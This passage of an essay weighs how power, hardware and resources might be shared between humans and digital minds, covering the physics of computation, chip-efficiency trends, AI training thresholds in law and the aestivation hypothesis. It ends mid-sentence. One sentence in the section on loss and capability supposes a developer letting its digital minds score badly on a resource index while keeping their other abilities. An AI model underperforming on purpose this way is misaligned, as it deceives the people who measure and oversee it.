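A reversible computer avoids erasing bits by keeping enough information at every step to run that step backwards, so it could use even less than 3 microwatts. *Engines of Parsimony* (Earley, 2020) calculates how much this helps as computers get bigger. If a computer's radius grows a hundredfold, its surface area grows 10,000-fold and its volume a millionfold. An ordinary computer can become at most 10,000 times faster, because its speed is limited by how much heat its surface can release. A reversible computer can become 100,000 times faster, which is still less than the growth in its volume because no real computer avoids heat entirely.

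Even a reversible computer needs energy to correct errors. Physicists once imagined one made of frictionless billiard balls, which would need no power after the first push. Earley recounts Charles Bennett's calculation that the gravity of turbulence in the atmospheres of nearby stars would be enough to ruin the balls' paths within a few hundred collisions. Reilly and Lloyd (2025) show in *Physical complexity and black hole quantum computers* that however rare errors are, the negentropy a computer uses to correct them grows in proportion to the length of the calculation. They propose free energy as a single measure of the physical resources a computation takes, because it determines both how many operations a system can perform and how much memory it can have.

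This is a good argument for measuring computation by free energy, but reversible computers can also use matter to save energy. They waste less energy when they run slowly. In Sandberg's blog post, a design that runs at 3% of full speed gives off a thousandth of the heat. A digital mind that slows its hardware this much can still think as fast as before if it can divide its work among about 32 times as much hardware, and it would then use about 1/32 of the power. If chips are scarce and power is plentiful, an official who counts only free energy would wrongly conclude that the mind's share has shrunk 32-fold, even though it now occupies 32 times as much material.

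Lloyd reports that engineers have built reversible circuits that give off considerably less heat than conventional ones. But Ho and colleagues leave reversible chips out of their estimate because such chips would require a substantial redesign.

### How much computing a mind takes

A digital mind might need much more or much less than 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second. In a 2020 report for the foundation Open Philanthropy, the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith judged it more likely than not that 10<sup>15</sup> is enough to match the human brain's abilities, given the right software. His estimates from different methods ranged from 10<sup>13</sup> to 10<sup>17</sup>, and he put the chance that more than 10<sup>21</sup> is needed at under 10%.

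Most of the disagreement is about which details of a brain matter. If only the signals between neurons matter, a computer can ignore most of the chemistry inside them, but if the chemistry matters too, it needs enormously more operations. Reilly and Lloyd use the broadest definition of an operation, counting every chemical bond that forms or breaks. On this count, a human body performs 10<sup>20</sup> to 10<sup>22</sup> operations a second, about as many as all the world's computers together. Most people would not expect a digital mind to reproduce the chemistry of a liver, so this figure is a poor guide to how many operations a mind needs.

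The table shows how much power a mind would use at different speeds if each operation were four-bit. Ho and colleagues consider four bits consistent with existing estimates of the brain's precision.

| Operations per second | One bit erased per operation, at room temperature | Ordinary chips at their estimated limit | Rubin chips today |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10<sup>13</sup> | 0.03 microwatts | 0.002 watts | 0.4 watts |
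| 10<sup>15</sup> | 3 microwatts | 0.2 watts | 36 watts |
| 10<sup>17</sup> | 0.3 milliwatts | 21 watts | 3.6 kilowatts |
| 10<sup>21</sup> | 3 watts | 210 kilowatts | 36 megawatts |

Whether digital minds will take little energy depends heavily on how many operations a second each one needs. At 10<sup>17</sup>, the best ordinary chips would only match the brain's 20 watts. At 10<sup>21</sup>, one digital mind would use more than two thirds of the island's dam's power. In Shulman and Bostrom's example, the energy that sustains a human for a month sustains ten digital minds for a year. If only the human's food counts, each digital mind gets 1.2 watts. Ordinary chips could run a mind on that much power only if it needs fewer than about 6 × 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second. If it needs many more, running it on 1.2 watts would take reversible computers or some other new kind of hardware.

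All these estimates are for minds with human abilities, but a digital mind could be much simpler. Bostrom and Shulman hold that a significant degree of consciousness requires significant computation, which would rule out extremely simple minds, but they do not say how much computation that is.

### Need and possible benefit

Suppose the island's engineers get each digital mind's power down to 3 microwatts, and solar panels remain banned. If the official distributes power by need, the hundred digital minds receive 0.3 milliwatts in total and the hundred humans receive 100 kilowatts, which leaves nearly 200 kilowatts unused. If the official instead sends each kilowatt wherever it supports the most standard lives, the digital minds receive all of it, because a kilowatt could run about 350 million digital minds but completes only one standard life for a human who already has land.

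Both results depend on n, the number of watts a digital mind needs. Its share by need is proportional to n, while the number of lives each watt can support is proportional to 1/n. Better hardware lowers n, so it shrinks digital minds' claims when power is distributed by need and enlarges them when it is distributed by benefit. Neither rule is satisfactory by itself. Distributing by need leaves two thirds of the island's power without an owner, and distributing by benefit lets the humans die even though there is more than enough power for everyone who already exists.

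Physics gives little reason to expect that digital minds will soon run out of uses for extra resources, as humans run out of uses for extra food. If they did, the second rule would be less extreme. A digital mind could use more hardware to think faster, remember more or make copies of itself. Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković (2017), in *That is not dead which can eternal lie*, assume that more resources help with almost any goal, whether it is gaining knowledge or creating as many happy minds as possible. Bostrom and Shulman think running the same program twice produces twice as much conscious experience. They also think a program that runs twice as fast has the same experience in half the time, so a mind with faster hardware could fit two years of life into one. If they are right, doubling the hardware can double the amount of experience at any scale.

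But more experience doesn't necessarily benefit a mind that already exists. If a digital mind uses another kilowatt to run 350 million copies, most of the benefit goes to the copies. People who think we should create as much good life as possible will count all of that benefit. Others think we owe resources only to minds that exist or will exist anyway, and they can reply that nobody is worse off if the copies are never made. On that view, the official should ask how much more the hundred existing digital minds could gain, which may not be much.

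Physics doesn't tell us at what point digital minds would stop benefiting from more resources. Even with signal delay, a single mind running at human speed could grow larger than Earth, though it might not be any happier at that size. Sandberg and colleagues mention that civilisations whose goals have an upper limit might be content to stay at home with the resources they have. The same could be true of a single mind, but its designer would decide whether its wants have a limit. If resources were allocated by how much each mind could benefit, a firm could increase its minds' share by giving them unlimited wants.

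### One quadrillionth each

Bostrom and Shulman suggest minimum levels for humans that don't depend on how much a person needs or could benefit. They think every person should at least have access to a fantastically good life. They see a plausible but weaker case that each person should have at least one quadrillionth (10<sup>−15</sup>) of the total resources in the accessible universe, assuming no aliens have a claim to them. For eight billion people, this comes to 0.0008% of the total. Bostrom and Shulman also think past generations might deserve to be equal beneficiaries. Including all the roughly 100 billion people who have ever lived would raise the share to about 0.01%.

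In one calculation, Sandberg and colleagues use a supercluster, a large group of galaxies, with a mass of 10<sup>43</sup> kilograms. One quadrillionth of that is 10<sup>28</sup> kilograms, or about five times the mass of Jupiter. They also estimate how much matter a civilisation could reach under different assumptions, and the share varies enormously depending on which matter is counted.

| What counts as a resource | Total mass | One quadrillionth |
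|---|---|---|
| Planets and other condensed matter in one supercluster | 3.9 × 10<sup>42</sup> kg | 2 Jupiters |
| Stars in the same supercluster | 2.7 × 10<sup>45</sup> kg | 1.4 Suns |
| All its matter, including gas and dark matter | 3.3 × 10<sup>47</sup> kg | about 170 Suns |
| All matter within reach at 99% of the speed of light | 2.3 × 10<sup>52</sup> kg | about 11 million Suns |

The last share is almost six billion times the first. Bostrom and Shulman don't specify a unit for measuring resources, and the choice of unit matters as much as the choice of region.

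If shares are measured by mass, somebody could hand over a share made entirely of dark matter, which makes up about 85% of the supercluster. Sandberg and colleagues think dark matter might serve as fuel, but they don't expect anyone to build computers from it, and a human couldn't live on it.

Total energy is proportional to mass (E = mc²), so counting total energy gives the same shares as counting mass, but counting usable energy gives different ones. A star turns less than a thousandth of its mass into light over its lifetime, so someone who owns only the star's light has far less energy than someone who owns the star and can convert all its matter. An owner who can only burn hydrogen would also value a planet of hydrogen very differently from a planet of iron of the same mass.

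Negentropy gives a stranger result. A large mass reaches its maximum entropy as a black hole, and Lloyd's formula for the bits that a black hole of mass m can hold is

I = 4πGm<sup>2</sup>/(ħc ln 2)

where G is the gravitational constant. Because m is squared, two equal masses have twice the capacity when combined that they have apart. If a quadrillion owners each took a quadrillionth of the supercluster's mass and kept it separate, their combined capacity would be only a quadrillionth of what the same matter would have in one black hole. Dividing the mass equally would thus destroy nearly all the negentropy on this count, though nobody knows how to use matter in this way.

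A share of five Jupiters is far more than any human needs. If all its atoms were suitable, it could store the memories of about 10<sup>37</sup> digital minds, at 10<sup>15</sup> bits each. Running them at 3 microwatts each would take about 100,000 times the Sun's output, so someone whose share came as matter could store far more minds than she could power for long. In absolute terms, each human's share uses up room for an astronomical number of lives. But it is only a quadrillionth of the total, so someone who cares about the fraction of possible good that humanity achieves would hardly notice the loss.

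The proposal's heading is about what humanity should receive, but a digital mind with equal moral status might claim a quadrillionth too. A quadrillion such claims would use up everything. At 3 microwatts each, a quadrillion digital minds would need about 3 gigawatts, roughly what three large power stations produce. Even at 0.2 watts each, on the best ordinary chips, they would need only about ten times the power the world uses today. A promise of one quadrillionth each can be kept only if copying a mind doesn't create another full claim.

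## Who gains when computers become more efficient

Suppose engineers halve the power that a digital mind needs. A fixed physical quota entitles the mind to a set amount of something physical, such as kilowatts or chips, so it keeps its full ration of electricity and can live better on it. A capability-indexed share entitles it to what the resources can do, such as a number of hours of running time, so it lives as before and half its ration returns to the common pool.

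Suppose each inhabitant of the island holds 1.5 kilowatts and solar panels are still banned. Humans then have 1.5 standard lives each and digital minds have 0.75, as in the equal-income market. Now suppose new chips cut the power needed for a digital standard life from 2 kilowatts to 1.

With a fixed quota, digital minds go from 0.75 to 1.5 standard lives each, and humans stay at 1.5. If the digital minds' share is instead indexed to their old standard of living, they stay at 0.75, which now takes 0.75 kilowatts each, and this frees 75 kilowatts in total. The humans could use 50 of those kilowatts to reach two standard lives each. They would then be farming the whole island and have no use for the other 25.

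An index can allow everyone's standard of living to rise. The official could promise everyone the same number of standard lives and raise that number whenever the dam can support it.

| Power per digital standard life | Fixed quota: human / digital | Share indexed to 0.75 lives: digital | Power freed by that index | Equal standard lives: everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 kW | 1.5 / 0.75 | 0.75 | none | 1.0 |
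| 1 kW | 1.5 / 1.5 | 0.75 | 75 kW | 1.5 |
| 0.5 kW | 1.5 / 3.0 | 0.75 | 112.5 kW | 2.0 |

In the middle row, the fixed quota gives everyone the same number of standard lives, but only because humans and digital minds happen to need the same power. If the power a digital mind needs halves again, the quota gives digital minds twice as many standard lives as humans.

### How fast computers improve

Operations per joule matters most for a ration of electricity. Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) found that the best AI chips double their efficiency about every two years. The H100 performed up to 1.4 trillion 16-bit operations per joule, and a Meta chip 2.1 trillion. If the power each digital mind needs fell at the same rate, it would drop from 2 kilowatts to 1 in just over two years. After ten years, a fixed quota of 1.5 kilowatts would support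 almost 22 digital standard lives. At that rate, ordinary chips would reach their estimated limit, about 170 times today's efficiency, in roughly 15 years.

Operations per dollar matter more if shares are paid as money. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, estimates that operations per dollar rose 49% a year, after inflation, from 2023 to the end of 2025. The estimate weights chips by spending and has a range of 36% to 66%. The rate was about 6% a year until mid-2024, then performance per dollar roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to a new generation of NVIDIA chips. An official who adjusted stipends by the average rate would have cut them too fast at first and too slowly afterwards.

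To compare chips that work on numbers of different sizes, Epoch AI multiplies each chip's operations per second by the number of bits in each number. The Rubin chip's four-bit rating is about 1,500 times its sixty-four-bit rating before this adjustment and about 95 times after it.

Algorithmic efficiency improves when developers need less compute to train a model of a given ability. It used to improve more slowly than it does now. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, found that the training compute needed to match a 2012 image-recognition program fell 44-fold by 2019, or about 1.7-fold a year. Moore's law, the old trend in chip improvement, would have given an 11-fold gain over the same period.

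Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated the recent rate for language models. They combined the results of 179 models on 38 tests into a single capability score C for each model, and assumed that

C = k log F + b

where F is the number of operations used in training, k is how much extra training compute raises the score, and b is the quality of the algorithms and data. Three families of Meta's Llama models, each trained by one recipe at several sizes, gave an average k of 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year. Reaching the same score therefore took less compute each year by a factor of

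e<sup>0.297/0.168</sup> ≈ 6

The factor is very uncertain because the three families gave different values of k. The plausible range is from no improvement to a 50-fold improvement. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of tenfold a year, with a range of 2 to 50, and attributes much of the gain to better training data rather than better algorithms.

Estimated efficiency gains are larger for matching an earlier model's capabilities. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* forecasts a gain of perhaps 20-fold over the next year, with a range of 2 to 200. A commenter on the post objected that the result is driven by a few models, such as Grok 3, whose developers had used a lot of compute to make up for inefficient algorithms, so almost any successor would look like a large improvement.

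Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that algorithmic progress has dominated the recent growth in models' capabilities. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train, including some that were more capable than any before them. Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

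### Cheaper successors and existing minds

Not all of these efficiency gains benefit a digital mind that already exists. A more efficient chip can run the same mind on less power. A better training method produces a new model that scores as well as the old one, but the old one still needs as much power as before. For example, Epoch AI describes a small language model, DistilBERT, that kept 97% of a larger model's abilities after training on 3% of the compute. A company would readily replace the larger model with it. If the larger model were a digital mind, giving its resources to DistilBERT would replace one individual with another, much as if an official answered a farmer's claim to land by feeding a different person who eats less.

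A capability-indexed share therefore has to specify whose capability it protects. If an official promises that the share will always be enough to reach a certain test score, she can keep that promise even after deleting every mind that existed when she made it. Hours of running time for a particular mind are a safer unit, provided the software running in those hours is still that mind.

Larger users may also gain more from the same discovery. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) gives an example with invented numbers, in which one technique makes training 1.1 times as efficient at 10<sup>20</sup> operations and 4 times as efficient at 10<sup>25</sup>. Epoch AI cites experiments in which replacing an older language model design with a modern one raised efficiency 6.3-fold at 10<sup>15</sup> operations and 26-fold at 3 × 10<sup>16</sup>.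 A larger and a smaller user could therefore become more unequal in what they can achieve, even if their quotas of operations stay fixed.

### How slowly human needs change

Human needs are not falling at a comparable rate. A body that uses 1,800 kilocalories a day will need about as much in 2036. Farmers get more from each field, and the world's cropland per person fell from about 0.24 hectares in 2001 to 0.19 in 2023, but that is only about 1% a year. Some of that decline came from fertiliser and irrigation, which replace land with other resources.

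| What is measured | Change per year | After ten years at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| Energy per operation, leading AI chips | divided by 1.4 | divided by 29 |
| Cost per operation, AI chips sold | divided by 1.49 | divided by 54 |
| Training compute for a given capability | divided by about 6, very uncertain | divided by 60 million |
| Cropland per person | divided by 1.01 | divided by 1.1 |

The sixfold rate in the third row may not last ten years, so the row is not a forecast. But even the slowest computer trend is far faster than the cropland trend. If an official fixes everyone's share in kilowatts and hectares today, digital minds will eventually live many times better than humans, unless the digital minds run short of something else or multiply.

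### Who earned the gain

One argument for letting digital minds keep the gain is that we usually let humans keep theirs. Suppose the island's humans insulate their houses and need only half a kilowatt per standard life. Using an index to hold them at 1.5 standard lives would take 0.75 kilowatts from each, or 75 kilowatts in all, the same amount taken from the digital minds. Most people would resent a government that confiscated the electricity they had saved. An official who lets humans keep such savings but takes them from digital minds would fail Shulman and Bostrom's test of whether we would accept the same rule for non-digital minds.

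The comparison with the householder is weaker when the digital minds did nothing to produce the saving. A digital mind that rewrites its own code to use less power has a claim like the householder's. But if a chip company on the mainland makes the breakthrough, the company is rewarded through the price of its chips, and the digital minds benefit because they happen to run on them. A fixed quota gives them that whole benefit, while humans would get no such windfall in a lifetime. People who think justice should correct for luck have a reason to prefer equal standard lives, which gave both groups 1.5 after the first halving. Those who think a fair initial division settles what each party may keep will prefer the fixed quota.

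Indexing can also prevent the improvement. A digital mind whose index follows its own needs has 0.75 standard lives whether or not it buys new chips. New chips aren't free, so it would do better to keep the old ones. It would also have no reason to fix inefficient software, because the index would cover the extra power.

The official could instead index the ration to the best available hardware. That restores the reason to upgrade, but a mind that can't afford new chips would have its ration cut to 0.75 kilowatts while it still needs 2 for a standard life. Until it could upgrade, its ration would support only 0.375 of a standard life.

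Regulators of human monopolies have tried to solve the same problem. In 1984 Britain began to cap the prices of its newly privatised telephone company for several years at a time, and the company kept whatever it saved until the next review. On the island, with chips improving by 40% a year, a digital mind reviewed every five years would rise from 0.75 standard lives to about 4. On the day of the review it would drop back to 0.75, a cut that a company's shareholders could absorb more easily than a mind could.

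Splitting the gain avoids the sudden drop. If digital minds keep half of the 75 kilowatts and humans get the other half, each digital mind has 1.125 standard lives and each human has 1.875. Both groups then want better chips, but the digital minds have half as much reason to pay for them.

Another method, which the economist Andrei Shleifer called yardstick competition in 1985, sets each firm's payment by the costs of similar firms. A digital mind that became more efficient than its peers would keep the difference, because its own resource use wouldn't affect its ration. This works only if the peers act separately. A single developer that runs all hundred digital minds could keep any of them from becoming more efficient, so the resource use that determines their rations would never fall.

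### Better lives or more minds

So far the number of digital minds has stayed at a hundred. If they hold 150 kilowatts as a group and can decide how to use it, the new chips let them choose between several outcomes:

- 100 digital minds with 1.5 standard lives each
- 150 digital minds with 1.0 each
- 200 digital minds with 0.75 each

The total is 150 standard lives in each case, so someone who counts only the total has no preference among them. Someone who cares about how the existing hundred fare will prefer the first, and someone who mainly wants minds to reach the basic standard could accept either of the first two. In the last case, nobody who was already alive gains from the improvement.

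Humans are unaffected as long as the group's quota is fixed. If each newcomer gets an equal quota, copying hurts humans as it did with equal incomes. With 200 digital minds on the island, humans fall from 1.5 standard lives to 1.0. Holding the index at 0.75 lives protects humans for a while, because the freed 75 kilowatts can support exactly 100 newcomers at that standard. After that, no more power can be freed until the chips improve again, and humans have received none of the gain.

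Companies today use efficiency gains to compute more. According to Epoch AI, the total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is growing 2.5-fold a year. Even if those chips become 40% more efficient each year, the electricity needed to run each quarter's chips still grows by about 80% a year. In 1865, the economist William Stanley Jevons described the same pattern in Britain, where more efficient steam engines had increased coal use by making steam power worth using for more things. Digital minds may not behave like companies, which buy chips to earn money. But a capability-indexed share can't be relied on to leave spare electricity for humans without a rule that stops new minds from using it.

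### How statisticians price a better computer

Governments already have to decide what counts as the same computer over time. If a laptop costs $1,000 this year and one twice as fast costs the same next year, they must decide whether the price has changed. For decades, US national accounts treated computer prices as constant. In the mid-1980s, government statisticians working with IBM began to adjust those prices for quality.

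The usual method is a hedonic price index, which estimates what buyers pay for each feature. A simple version fits sales data to

log P = a<sub>t</sub> + β log S + γ log M

where P is the price, S is speed and M is memory. The term a<sub>t</sub> picks up how the price of an unchanged machine moves from year to year. Suppose β is 0.4. Doubling the speed then raises a computer's price by a factor of 2<sup>0.4</sup>, or 1.32. A laptop that is twice as fast at the same price has therefore become 24% cheaper after adjustment, not 50%.

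For a digital mind that lives by computing, the difference is large. If speed is all it needs, a stipend that follows the hedonic index falls by 24% but still buys 52% more running time. A stipend that follows operations per dollar falls by half and buys the same running time as before. The hedonic index reflects what ordinary buyers will pay for speed, and most of them have little use for twice the speed.

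An index that follows operations can also fail in the other direction, by giving a mind too little. Epoch AI bases its figures on the peak performance listed on each chip's specification sheet, and warns that real work may run much slower. Suppose a chip's peak speed doubles and the index halves a mind's stipend. If that mind's speed depends mostly on memory, so that it runs only 20% faster, it is left with 60% of its former running time.

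If a price index tracks finished results instead of chips, it depends on which task is chosen. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites estimates that the price of AI output, at a fixed level of performance, has fallen by anywhere from 10-fold to 1,000-fold a year. It also cites an estimate that the cost of correctly answering a mathematics problem fell 24.5-fold a year on one set of problems and 3.23-fold on a harder set. Neither set has much to do with what a digital mind needs to stay alive, yet a stipend indexed to the first would fall to about 4% of its value within a year, and one indexed to the second would fall to 31%.

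### Training thresholds in AI law

Lawmakers wanted to regulate the most capable AI models, but capability is hard to define, so they set thresholds based on the number of operations used in training. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), passed in 2025, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, according to National Law Review. It places its heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The European Union's AI Act uses a lower threshold and presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations, according to Secure Privacy.

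A threshold set at a fixed number of operations becomes outdated, just as a fixed quota of kilowatts does. At Ho and colleagues' central rate, a model that took 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train when California passed its law would take about 1.7 × 10<sup>25</sup> a year later and 3 × 10<sup>24</sup> after two years, which is below even the European threshold. A spending threshold becomes outdated faster still, because chips also get cheaper. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) uses rates of about 1.3-fold a year for hardware prices and 3-fold for algorithms, which together cut the cost of a given capability to roughly a quarter each year. Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* describes a Michigan bill that uses spending instead of operations and covers any company that spent $100 million in a year, with at least $5 million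 of it on one model.

Kaplan's figures suggest that the California threshold already excludes models it was meant to cover. Some of the 2026 Claude models trained with fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> operations were among the world's most capable at release. In *backslashN's Shortform*, backslashN (2026) notes that this count includes both the first and later stages of training, and calls the low total bad news for treaties that would rely on monitoring compute. A commenter replies that the figure covers only most of the year's models, so Anthropic's largest may still exceed the threshold.

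Both laws provide for updates. The European Commission can change the AI Act's threshold by a delegated act, without a new law, and the Act lists algorithmic improvements as a reason to do so. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk. California's process is weaker. An early version of the bill let the state's Attorney General change by regulation which developers the law covers, but lawmakers replaced this power with an annual report of recommendations to the legislature, according to a California Assembly analysis. The first report is due by 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*.

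In its report, the California Department of Technology has to consider whether developers can tell before training a model if the law will cover them, whether the definition is simple, and whether outsiders can verify it. A count of operations does well on all three. So does a quota of kilowatts, and this is the best practical argument for physical quotas in general. An official can check them with a meter, although over time, what they measure corresponds less closely to what people care about.

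Measuring capability directly has proved difficult. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that companies set limits using pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of its training. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) found that OpenAI's loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did between 2022 and 2025. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* reports that other indicators of capability did not speed up to match.

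Kaplan's reply to Pachocki gives one reason why a model's loss and its capability can diverge. Loss doesn't measure the effect of reinforcement learning, a later stage in which a model practises tasks and training rewards its successes. Three successive Claude models had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's own capability index. A limit on loss alone could therefore lead developers to do more reinforcement learning. Similarly, if an index were used to share resources, a developer that wanted a larger ration for its digital minds could let them score badly on whatever the index tests while keeping their other abilities.

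### Altman's universal basic compute

On the *All-In* podcast in May 2024, Sam Altman wondered whether the future might need "universal basic compute" more than universal basic income. Every human would get a share of the compute of GPT-7, a future OpenAI model, and could use it, resell it, or donate it to a cause such as cancer research. In a 2025 interview he described a similar scheme that would divide part of the world's annual output of AI tokens equally among everyone.

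Altman's proposal was still being discussed in June 2026, when a headline in the Bahraini newspaper Al-Bilad presented it as a share of AI power in place of a salary (*سام ألتمان يقترح حلاً مثيراً للجدل*, 2026). He was also still worried about ownership in August, when he voiced fears that control of AI could end up in too few hands (Wheatley, 2026, *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered in*).

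"A slice of GPT-7's compute" could mean a fixed amount of chip time (a physical quota), a fixed number of tokens at GPT-7's level (a capability-indexed share), or a fraction of whatever compute there is. The word "slice" most naturally suggests a fraction.

Suppose 1,000 people share a pool of 1,000 chips. A year later, each chip produces twice as many tokens, the pool has grown to 2,500 chips, and more recipients share it, perhaps because digital minds now qualify.

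| What each recipient owns | Tokens each, if recipients double | Tokens each, if recipients quadruple |
|---|---|---|
| The time of one chip | 2 times as many | 2 times as many, but there are chips for only 62% of them |
| An equal fraction of the pool | 2.5 times as many | 1.25 times as many |
| Last year's number of tokens | the same, using 1,000 of the chips | the same, using 2,000 of the chips |

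A promise of a fraction of the pool is the only one of these promises that the owner of the chips can always keep, whatever happens to technology or population. It also guarantees the least, because what a recipient gets can shrink to almost nothing.

The right to resell tokens or chip time matters most to people who need food. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* reports that the price per token, at equal performance, fell more than tenfold between April 2023 and March 2025. If that happened again, a human who lived by selling a fixed number of tokens worth $1,000 a month would earn less than $100 two years later. The same value of chip time would still bring in about $450 if its price followed Epoch AI's figures for chips.

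These losses matter much less to a digital mind, since it can use the slice to run itself. On the island with solar panels, a slice that ran one digital mind at the basic standard would be worth 2 kilowatts, or 1% of the 201 kilowatts that a human standard life requires. After the new chips, the slice would be worth only 1 kilowatt to a human, but it would still run one digital mind. A compute grant that keeps a human alive would therefore have to grow as computers improve, whereas a capability index would shrink it.

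Altman's proposal treats GPT-7 as equipment. If GPT-7 were a digital mind, anyone with the right to use, sell or donate a slice of its compute would control part of the processing it needs to live. Dividing all that compute among humans would leave GPT-7 with no share of its own.

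## Whether it matters when resources are used

Because computers are improving, a digital mind also has a reason to put off using its share. Suppose the energy a computer uses per operation halves every two and a half years, a little slower than AI chips have improved recently. A kilowatt-hour that one of the island's digital minds stores today will then do 16 times as much computing in ten years. A human's body won't become more efficient in that time, and she has to keep eating throughout it. So even if a rule gives both of them the same number of joules, their shares may be unequal, because only the digital mind can choose when to use the energy.

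### Pausing a mind and saving its power

Somebody can pause a digital mind by saving the contents of its memory and switching off its processors. If the record survives and somebody restarts the mind, it carries on from where it stopped, and the gap feels no longer than a dreamless sleep. Some people would doubt that the restarted mind is the same individual, but suppose that the island's digital minds can pause without harm and can always move to the newest chips.

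A digital standard life takes 2 kilowatts today. A mind that pauses for ten years and saves all that power ends up with 175,200 kilowatt-hours. By then a standard life takes only 0.125 kilowatts, so the saved energy lasts 160 years. If the mind had kept running on its 2 kilowatts and upgraded its chips as they improved, it would have had enough computing for about 54 years of standard life. Pausing roughly triples what the mind gets from the same electricity, but it misses ten years of everyone else's lives.

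At this rate of improvement, a kilowatt-hour does 32% more computing each year. Waiting a year therefore yields more computing as long as the stored energy shrinks by less than 24% in that time. If chips improved at this rate forever, a mind that wanted as much computing as possible would always do better to wait another year, and would never run at all. But ordinary chips can probably improve only about 170-fold, which would take about 18 years at this rate. A mind that stayed paused after that would gain nothing unless engineers were developing a new kind of hardware. Those engineers have to stay awake, so if the digital minds design the chips themselves, they can't all pause at once.

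Storing the energy takes space. With a dam 100 metres high, storing one kilowatt-hour takes about 3.7 cubic metres of water. If all hundred digital minds saved energy for ten years, they would need 64 million cubic metres, enough to cover the island's 100 hectares of usable land to a depth of 64 metres. Their energy storage could therefore flood farmland, even though they don't use farmland themselves.

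### What a borrowed kilowatt-hour is worth

A paused mind can save its power for later without a reservoir if somebody else can use it now and return it later. Suppose a drought cuts the dam's output from 300 kilowatts to 200 for a year. If everyone lost a third of their electricity, humans and digital minds would all fall below the basic standard. The digital minds could instead take turns, with half of them paused at any time. The humans would keep their full 100 kilowatts, and each digital mind would live at the basic standard for half the year and give up 8,760 kilowatt-hours.

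Ten years later, a wet year leaves the dam with power to spare, and the humans want to return what they borrowed. If they return the same amount of energy, each digital mind gets eight years of running time for the half year it gave up. If they return the same amount of running time, they owe only a sixteenth of the energy. This is the choice between a fixed physical quota and a capability-indexed share, applied to a loan. The humans might reasonably agree to return all the energy, because power in a wet year could not have replaced the power they needed during the drought.

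Being able to survive a pause can also put digital minds at a disadvantage, because officials will be tempted to switch them off in every shortage. If officials never restart them, pausing them is no different from killing them. A rule that lets officials pause digital minds therefore needs to limit how long each pause can last and provide some compensation for the time missed.

### The case for waiting until the universe is colder

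A much more ambitious argument for waiting comes from physics. In *Time Without End* (1979), the physicist Freeman Dyson asked how long life could last in a universe that expands forever. He found that life could process an unlimited amount of information with a finite amount of energy. As the universe cooled, living things would think more slowly and use less energy per thought. They could also hibernate to stretch their energy and allow time to get rid of heat.

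The physicists Lawrence Krauss and Glenn Starkman criticised this plan in 2000. One problem they found was that anyone in a universe like Dyson's would receive only a finite number of photons from the cosmic background radiation, the faint glow left over from the early universe. Everything would eventually lose thermal contact with this radiation.

Sandberg and colleagues returned to the idea of hibernation in 2017, assuming that the expansion of the universe is accelerating. They called it aestivation, the word for sleeping through a hot summer, and offered it as a reason why we see no aliens. Advanced civilisations might have claimed their territory long ago and gone to sleep until the universe is colder. The argument has five steps:

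1. By Landauer's principle, erasing a bit by releasing heat into surroundings at temperature T takes at least kT ln 2 of work. Even reversible computers have to erase some bits.
2. Refrigeration takes work too, so it is most efficient to release heat into the coldest surroundings that nature provides. In the far future, that will be the background radiation, which is now at 2.7 kelvin.
3. The expansion of the universe cools this radiation. In the long run its temperature follows T<sub>0</sub>e<sup>−Ht</sup>, where T<sub>0</sub> is the starting temperature, t is time and H is the rate of expansion. It will halve about every 12 billion years.
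4. The cooling stops at about 2.7 × 10<sup>−30</sup> kelvin, after roughly 1.4 trillion years, because the horizon of an accelerating universe gives off a little radiation of its own. (*A technological capability scale for civilizations from the Kardashev and Barrow scales* (2026) gives a slightly lower temperature, 2.2 × 10<sup>−30</sup> kelvin.)
5. The final temperature is about 10<sup>30</sup> times lower than today's, so a joule saved until then could erase about 10<sup>30</sup> times as many bits.

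If this is right, the energy in Earth's mass could power more computing in the far future than the energy of the whole observable universe could today. The minimum temperature also gives the sleepers a reason to wake up eventually. Without a minimum, they would always gain by waiting longer, as a digital mind would if chips improved forever.

Even if the argument's assumptions hold, a civilisation would struggle to get the full 10<sup>30</sup>-fold gain. At 10<sup>−30</sup> kelvin, heat escapes so slowly that the civilisation would have to pause for 100 quadrillion years after each erasure. Below about 10<sup>−8</sup> kelvin, quantum effects replace heat as the main source of errors. Sandberg and colleagues describe a more realistic civilisation that runs at that temperature, which the background radiation will reach in about 270 billion years. It would compute about 270 million times more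 than it could by computing today.

Sandberg and colleagues make six assumptions to explain why we see no aliens: some civilisations matured long before ours, they can expand over large regions, they have solved their internal coordination problems, they can defend what they hold, at least some choose to sleep, and their sleep is hard to see. Whether waiting increases the value of a share doesn't depend on the first or the last. It does depend on the owner keeping control of the resources, stopping its own members from using them early, and caring little about when the computing happens.

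The owner also has to value something that comes from computing. Sandberg and colleagues accept that temperature would stop mattering if energy could be turned into value without computation. Similarly, the argument fits food badly because a meal wouldn't give a human more nourishment in a colder universe.

If the argument were sound, each joule that humans use today would deprive later digital minds of up to 10<sup>30</sup> times as many erasures as it could power now.

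### Why waiting does not save negentropy

To find out where the argument goes wrong, Bennett and colleagues built a model in which its conclusion holds. It has four parts:

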